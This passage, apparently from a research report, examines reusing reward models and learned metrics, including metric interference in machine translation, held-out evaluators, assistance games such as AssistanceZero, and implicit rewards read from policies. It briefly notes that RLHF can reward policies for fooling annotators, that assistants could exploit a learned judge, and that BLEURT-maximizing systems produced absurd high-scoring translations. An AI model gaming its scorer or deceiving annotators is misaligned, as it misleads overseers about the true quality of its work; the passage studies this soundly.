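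One-word answers differ greatly from ordinary use, and Christian and colleagues didn't train policies against these reward models to see whether the leaning carried over. But the controlled runs do show that the base model caused the leaning, since nothing else differed. If a developer uses one reward model to select the data, train the policy and grade the outcome, a leaning of this kind is scored as quality at every stage. A second reward model built on the same base may well share it, even if trained on fresh preference data.

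### When a scorer grades its own selections

A reward model can overstate the gain in quality when it grades responses it selected. Suppose its score is a response's true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 points above average. Half of that is real quality and half is error, because selection favours both equally. If the same reward model grades the result, the apparent gain is 2.5, twice the true gain of 1.25. A grader with unrelated errors would show a gain of 1.25 on average, while one whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the selector's would show about 1.9. More test prompts wouldn't remove the inflation.

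Machine translation researchers have dealt with this problem the longest. The field's learned quality metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are effectively reward models. They are networks trained on human ratings to score a translation against its source text and sometimes a reference translation. Developers have used them to filter training data, choose among candidate translations, provide a training signal and compare finished systems. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the overlap between these roles *metric interference*.

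One experiment tested filtering by training the same small language model, Gemma 2B, on four different sets of 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One set was chosen at random, and each of the other three contained the examples that a different metric scored highest. The table shows how three metrics graded the four resulting models on English-to-Chinese translation.

| Training data chosen by | COMETKiwi (higher is better) | xCOMET (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
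| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| COMETKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Filtering beats random sampling on all three metrics, so the improvement is probably real. But each metric gives the highest score to the system trained on the data it selected, so each points to a different filter as the best. A developer using only one of these metrics would see a clear winner but have little evidence that it was the best filter.

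Using a metric to choose the final translation causes larger distortions. Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates per sentence and used *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which scores each candidate using the others as references and returns the one with the highest average score. With COMET as the metric, the COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38. According to a published conversion, a gain that large normally means there is a more than 90% chance that people would prefer the new system. Yet BLEURT, another learned metric, fell slightly, and chrF, a formula that counts matching character sequences, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Among translations whose chrF score hadn't changed, COMET scores still rose by almost two points on average.

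Language models used as judges have the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting translations with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, raised the average Prometheus rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with COMET raised the Prometheus rating by only 0.04.

In a public competition in 2024, automatic metrics gave first place in all 11 language pairs to a system that chose its translations with COMET, but human judges did not. For comparisons involving this system, Pombal and colleagues measured how closely several metrics matched the human ranking and its degree of certainty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820. Grading with MetricX or xCOMET, which played no part in the selection, would therefore not have helped, probably because they were trained on similar ratings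 with similar architectures and so share many of COMET's errors.

Interference was weaker for filtering than for choosing the final output, which makes sense because a filter affects the output only through what the system learns. Training a system directly to maximize a metric can be worse than either. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems trained to maximize BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores.

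### What an independent check costs

A held-out evaluator is a scorer that takes no part in selection or training. A developer can add one and still save resources through reuse. In the earlier example, a reward model took 10,000 units to build and 100,000 to score 100,000 responses. A second one of the same kind, used only to grade 1,000 test responses, would add 11,000 units, or 10%. The total rises much more if the developer wants an ensemble of three reward models for every use, because building and scoring would each take three times as many units, for a total of 330,000.

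Preference data needn't be a serious obstacle either, even if the developer splits it in half between the two reward models, as Anthropic did. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula with $p = 1$, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 lowers the upper bound on the gain by less than 3%, though the loss is larger when few comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. Splitting the data exposes errors caused by chance features of one training set, but not errors from the annotators or the base model, which both models share.

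For those, the evaluator should start from a different base model than the policy, but in the PPO experiments the best reward models started from the same model as the policy. One reward model is therefore unlikely to be the best choice for both training a policy and grading it.

Averaging several scorers helps only if their errors differ. In the translation competition, the organizers' combination of metrics agreed with people no better than COMET alone. Pombal and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected, and replaced the compromised scores with its predictions. Agreement with people stayed at 0.828 overall and rose from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems. Basing the correction only on metrics that also use a human reference translation raised the overall figure to 0.851. Information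 that was unavailable during selection seems to help more than another score based on the same text, but this approach requires human-written references.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) combines several of these precautions. It uses the metric KIWI22 only to choose among translations, and grades the results with five other metrics that all use reference translations. One of the five, xCOMET, belongs to the same family as KIWI22 and offers the least protection against shared errors. BLEU and chrF++ count matching words and characters, so they are unlikely to share a neural network's errors, but they are crude. The researchers added human judgements for English to Japanese, one of seven language pairs.

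When tasks have known answers, as in Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, an exact check is inexpensive and shares none of the scorer's biases. For open-ended work, people remain the best outside check, and the number of comparisons needed depends on how small a difference the developer needs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a 56% preference, like the one between the best and worst policies in Frick and colleagues' test, requires about 540 comparisons. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands used to train a reward model, but the developer has to collect new comparisons for every new policy.

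## What assistance games leave behind for reuse

Every use of a reward model described so far depends on a scorer that exists apart from the policy. An assistance game instead produces an assistant that works out what a person wants while helping them. A developer who chooses this approach may therefore lose best-of-n sampling, filtering, labelling and automated grading, depending on what the game contains and what remains after training.

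### The players and what they know

In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a reward, but only the human knows the goal at the start. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped introduce the framework, described this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the big difference between the two players.

Laidlaw and colleagues write the goal as a set of reward parameters $\theta$. For a robot that is baking a pie for someone called Alice, $\theta$ could be the filling she wants. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the human takes an action $a^H_t$, the assistant takes an action $a^R_t$, and both receive the reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$. The human policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ depends on the goal. The assistant policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ depends only on $h_t$, the history of states and actions so far. The two players try to maximize

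$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The function $R$ is part of the game from the start, and only the value of $\theta$ is hidden. To infer it, the assistant needs a *human model*, an assumption about how people with different goals behave. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want an apple, blueberry or cherry pie. Under the human model, she takes cherries out of the fridge with a probability of 80% if she wants a cherry pie and 10% otherwise. When she takes them out, the assistant raises its probability that she wants a cherry pie from 33% to $0.8/(0.8+0.1+0.1)$, or 80%. But if Alice snacks on cherries and takes them out equally often whichever pie she wants, the probability should stay at 33%, and the assistant's estimate is too high.

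### Acting before the goal is clear

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, makes the best-known case for this design. Rohin Shah explained it on the podcast TalkRL. In reward learning, one module infers what the human wants and another acts on the result, much like the two-step design behind reward models. In assistance, a single module does both, so its plans can account for what it expects to learn later.

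In Shah's example, Alice is still at the office when the robot starts on her pie, so it can't ask her which filling she wants. The crust is the same for all three pies. Suppose a pie takes an hour, half of it for the crust, and Alice gets home at six. A robot that guesses the filling has a pie ready by then, but is right only a third of the time. A robot that has to settle the goal before acting starts at six and finishes at seven. The assisting robot makes the crust, asks Alice about the filling when she arrives, and has the right pie ready at half past six.

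Shah describes two more benefits. The assistant asks only questions that could matter for its plans, whereas a robot that tries to learn the whole reward function might ask irrelevant ones, such as where Alice would hide from Martians. The assistant can also learn from Alice's actions while it helps her. If she starts collecting ingredients, it can fetch the mixing bowl right away, whereas a reward learner would watch her bake one cake before helping with the next.

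The paper also shows that these benefits disappear when all the communication comes before all the action, because assistance and reward learning are then equivalent. Separating learning from acting is therefore a disadvantage only when the two can usefully overlap, as they do in most conversations longer than one question and one answer. According to Shah, alternating between the two modules, say ten steps of each, doesn't solve the problem, because neither can plan around what the other will do.

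Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that RLHF can reward a policy for fooling annotators, because the reward depends on their approval. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person's goal was met, so deceiving the person earns nothing. They add that training for highly rated single responses discourages a chatbot from hedging or asking what the user meant.

This is a strong case for systems that behave as assistants but a weaker one against reward models, because Shah distinguishes what a system does from how a developer trains it. Learning from human feedback can produce such a system. For example, a reward model that scored whole conversations could reward a question that led to a better answer three turns later.

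### The argument from reuse

The argument against assistance games runs as follows:

1. Selecting, filtering, labelling and grading all require a function that scores outputs, including outputs from other systems.
2. Reward modelling produces such a function as a separate network.
3. Solving an assistance game produces a policy, which outputs actions and is fitted to one environment and one human model.
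4. An assistance game therefore leaves a developer nothing to use for those other jobs.

This is an inference from how the two methods work. Wu's survey comes closest to making the argument, but it compares reusable reward models with rules and raw preference data. Shah and Laidlaw and colleagues compare the approaches by how well the resulting assistant behaves, not by what else a developer could do with the parts.

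The first two steps are sound, subject to the limits on portability that theory and experiments have found. The weak point is the inference from "the product is a policy" to "nothing else remains". AssistanceZero, the largest worked example of an assistance game so far, shows why.

### Inside AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built their game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. The human sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Each of the grid's 1,100 positions can hold one of ten block types (counting air), and there are about $10^{400}$ possible houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

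Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, but it built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it mainly learned from the reward to stop placing them. They suspected that PPO was failing because it had to use one noisy signal to learn both what the house looked like and what to do about it.

AssistanceZero separates them. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network reads the history and has four output layers, or heads:

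- The policy head proposes the assistant's next action.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives, for each position in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

The search needs the last two heads because the assistant can't simulate a move without estimating what the move is worth and how the human will respond. Each head has its own term in the training loss. So the method, which was meant to merge learning and acting, worked only after its developers partly separated them. The two remain connected through the shared network and the search, and this connection lets the assistant plan under uncertainty.

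The table shows results with two simulated humans. One only imitates recorded players and finishes 71% of the house on its own. The other also plans ahead and finishes 90%, which is why it takes more actions.

| Simulated human | Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | None | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 191 | 7.2% |
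| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

After training, the assistant did just as well with search switched off, using only its policy head (the part that outputs actions), so users need only that part.

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing the other wrong blocks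 after someone removed one or two.

The imitation assistant was a fairly weak baseline. Its examples of expert help came from nine recorded episodes, although it had first trained on 10,000 simulated ones. There was no full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF normally compares single responses, and it is hard to judge whether an assistant should have stepped left or up. But people can also compare videos of longer stretches of behavior, a method Shah mentions, so a reward model for this game seems feasible. The experiment therefore shows that assistance training beat imitation, but not how it would have compared with a policy trained on a learned reward.

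### The parts that could serve again

The most reusable part of this assistance game is the scorer, which existed before training began. It consists of a collection of house plans and a program that counts the remaining block changes. Like a rule-based checker, it can grade any assistant in this game, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to grade all of theirs.

The human model is reusable too. The researchers recorded five people over 18 episodes, half with the person building alone and half with an experienced player helping, and built eight candidate models. Two of these learned to build quickly through reinforcement learning, without the recordings. They predicted real players' actions very badly and finished 99% to 100% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for the people. The best pure imitation model predicted actions well but finished only 41% in that time, probably because small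 errors accumulated. Adding planning to imitation raised this to 75%, with predictions almost as good.

Laidlaw and colleagues used these models for several purposes, as developers do with reward models. An imitation model generated the 10,000 practice episodes for the baseline, and the planning version was used to both train and test the final assistant. Using the same model for training and testing carries the same risk as using a reward model to evaluate outputs it was used to select, because an assistant can adapt to quirks of its simulated partner that real people don't share. To guard against this, the researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others, and then ran tests with real people.

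Eighteen episodes is far less data than the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a typical reward model. It was enough for one building game with a fixed set of moves, but a model of people asking for legal advice or help with a poem would have to cover far more.

Errors in a human model can do serious damage. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied a person who chooses repeatedly between options without knowing at first which one they like best. The person suggests an option, the assistant takes that option or another, and the person sees the result. Assistants with the correct model of how the person learns could help. Assistants that assumed the person already knew their preferences did worse than no assistant for all but one type of simulated person. An assistant that mistakes early experiments for settled preferences can even keep the person from finding out what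 they like. A developer who reuses a flawed human model passes its errors on to every assistant trained with it.

The reward-parameter head comes closest to a reward model. Together with the known function $R$, it can score an action that some other assistant proposes. Leaving out the human's simultaneous action, the expected reward is

$$\bar r(h,a) = \sum_{\theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h)\, R(s,a;\theta),$$

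where $\hat p(\theta \mid h)$ is the head's estimate of the goal given the history. If the head gives a probability of 70% that an empty position should hold a brick, placing one there scores $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. At 40%, it scores −0.2. A developer could rank several proposed moves this way, which is best-of-n sampling in all but name.

This score applies only to one person's house at one moment, and it covers only the immediate move, so a useful step towards the far wall scores zero. The head was trained on games between its own assistant and one human model, and its predictions may be less accurate for histories that another assistant has shaped. It also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and needed an added penalty to keep its predictions stable. The value head accounts for later moves, but it estimates what will happen if this assistant and this human continue, so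 it is poorly suited to evaluating a different assistant.

Shah mentions another kind of reusable test in the same interview. He and his co-authors borrowed unit tests from software engineering, writing down situations in which the right action is obvious and checking whether an agent takes it. All the agents they tried failed many of these tests. The tests don't require a learned scorer or a simulated person, and anyone can run them on a new agent.

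Some assistants leave behind no estimate of the user's goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is how strongly their actions influence what happens next. The assistant might clear an obstacle from someone's path without estimating where they are going. Training produces an estimate of the person's influence, which could in principle help to compare assistants, but a developer couldn't use it to tell a good answer from a bad one.

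### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how the method might work for language models. The messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the reward parameters. A language model would play a user who has been given one of these descriptions, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the task was complete. For programming, a set of hidden tests could replace the judge.

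Adding this judge brings back a reusable evaluator. It is a generative judge much like those that companies already use in training, and a developer could apply it to conversations from any assistant. It could also filter simulated conversations for a fine-tuning dataset, or pick the better of two conversations for DPO. But it would also bring back all the problems of learned scorers. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still learn to exploit the judge.

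Unlike an ordinary reward model, this judge receives the task description. That information can be very valuable, as Ma and colleagues found when they gave Gemini the list of a user's wishes. But a real user's goal usually isn't written down. The judge can therefore help with training and with tests on prepared tasks, but it can't choose among 16 draft replies to a live customer unless something first guesses the goal. A reward-parameter head could supply the guess, and the developer could average the judge's scores over several likely goals, though each added goal would require another call to the judge.

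### Reading a reward back from a policy

A developer might also try to extract a score from the assistant policy itself. DPO suggests this is possible because, as Lambert stresses, it fits a reward model even though it trains only a policy network. With the tablecloth scores and $\beta = 1$, reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of the four responses from 25% each to 59%, 27%, 9% and 5%. Taking $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the unrounded probabilities gives 0.87 for A, 0.07 for B, −1.03 for C and −1.63 for D. Each is 1.13 below the original score, so this method recovers the differences between the scores exactly.

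Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, point out that a reward can be derived from any language model $\pi$ and any reference $\pi_0$ by treating $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward for which $\pi$ is the best policy. But the rewards depend on the reference. If the reference had given A 70% and the others 10% each, the same trained policy would yield −0.16 for A, 0.98 for B, −0.12 for C and −0.72 for D. The incomplete instructions (B) would now rank first and the full ones (A) third. The score measures how training changed the policy, so it is informative only if the developer knows which policy training started from.

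People do use these scores for language models, where the starting point is usually known. *Dr. SoW* (2024) labels preference pairs with the ratio between a model after DPO and the same model before it. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses such scores for further training, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between two of them to decide which pairs to keep.

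Policy-based scores are often less reliable than those of a standalone reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same data with the same loss, starting from six language models. The standalone models usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses better. Policy-based scores depend more on the exact words, because raising the probability of one sentence doesn't necessarily raise the probability of another with the same meaning. On unfamiliar subjects (mathematics and code), the policy-based scores did as well or better.

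Razin and colleagues tested whether a policy judges badly because it also has to be able to write good answers. The puzzle was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The policy-based scorer told right routes from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the standalone scorer's 98.0%, even though the same policy failed to write a single correct route.

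Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, go further and rebuild a separate reward network from a trained model. They sample one response from that model and several from the model it started as, then train the network to pick out the trained model's response. The network's scores correlated with the original rewards at 0.89 or higher in every setup, and policies trained on those scores were about evenly matched with the original policies. They did this to find flaws in the reward that a policy had learned to exploit, so the rebuilt network is meant to contain those flaws. This looks like a workable way to recover much of a lost reward model if both versions of the policy have been kept.

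An assistance policy is a much worse candidate. AssistanceZero learns to match the results of its search, and no KL penalty ties it to a reference policy, so the formula's derivation doesn't apply. Its actions also come in sequences, which creates a deeper ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives all the rewards that would explain a policy in a sequential task where the agent also gets credit for keeping its choices varied:

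$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big] + \nu_t(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\nu$ is any function that assigns a value to each state and is zero at the end. Each choice of $\nu$ gives a different reward but the same behavior.

Suppose an assistant asks Alice about the filling 80% of the time and starts an apple pie 20% of the time. Since $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, one explanation is that asking is worth 1.39 more than starting and later rewards don't differ. Another is that asking is worth 0.61 less, because it is a nuisance, but her answer leads to a stage worth 2 more. With $\gamma = 1$ the difference is again 1.39, so watching the assistant with Alice would never reveal which reward is right. If the user never replies, however, the best policy still asks 80% of the time under the first reward but only 35% of the time under the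 second.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that this freedom to assign values to states is the only ambiguity as long as the environment's rules stay fixed and known. In an assistance game, though, those rules include the person, since, as Shah explains, one can treat Alice's behavior as part of how the environment changes from one state to the next. A reward inferred from the assistant's actions therefore depends on one model of human behavior and may fail with people who behave differently.

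The policy also acts on an estimate of $\theta$. Early in an episode its choices reflect an average over many possible goals, and later they reflect what this particular user seems to want. Inferring the reward from those choices, even perfectly, would recover only this changing mixture. The reward-parameter head outputs the estimate directly, so anyone with access to the network would do better to use that head.

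### Why few systems use the approach

Laidlaw and colleagues say researchers have mostly avoided assistance games in complex settings because the computation seemed infeasible and nobody had a good enough human model. Shah and colleagues had shown that, for a fixed human policy, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. An exact solution must track the probability of every possible goal. AssistanceZero avoids this by predicting each of the 1,100 grid positions separately, which takes 11,000 probabilities instead of $10^{400}$.

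In a 2026 retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan, first author on the 2019 bandit study, still thinks its central point is right, that people often discover their preferences by trying things. But Chan adds that the setting may have been too simple to be interesting, and that it wasn't clear how to build the insight into a usable algorithm. The study avoided that question by using general-purpose reinforcement learning to find the assistants' strategies. Chan thinks even a toy application with data from real people would have made the study much stronger. AssistanceZero supplied something like that for assistance games in general, six years after the study, though its human model has the plan of the house from the start and so has no preferences to discover.

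*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward. Even a small game with ten goals and five actions for each player has $5^{10} \times 5^5$ pairs of fixed policies, or about 30 billion.

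Their algorithms achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the total reward of the best pair, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. The shortfall is on the order of $T^{3/4}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 or 0.01 per round, with each round's reward between 0 and 1. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large class of problems believed to be hard. This limit is for the worst case, and a particular game with more structure, like building houses, may be much easier.

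The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which real users won't do. The game also supports the third step of the reuse argument, because the assistant's policy is only a table of responses to the human's actions. If Alice and her robot have settled on a blue bowl as the sign for blueberry, the robot will misinterpret a neighbor who puts out the same bowl for apples. Only the learning algorithm carries over, so the robot and the neighbor would have to start again with a new table.
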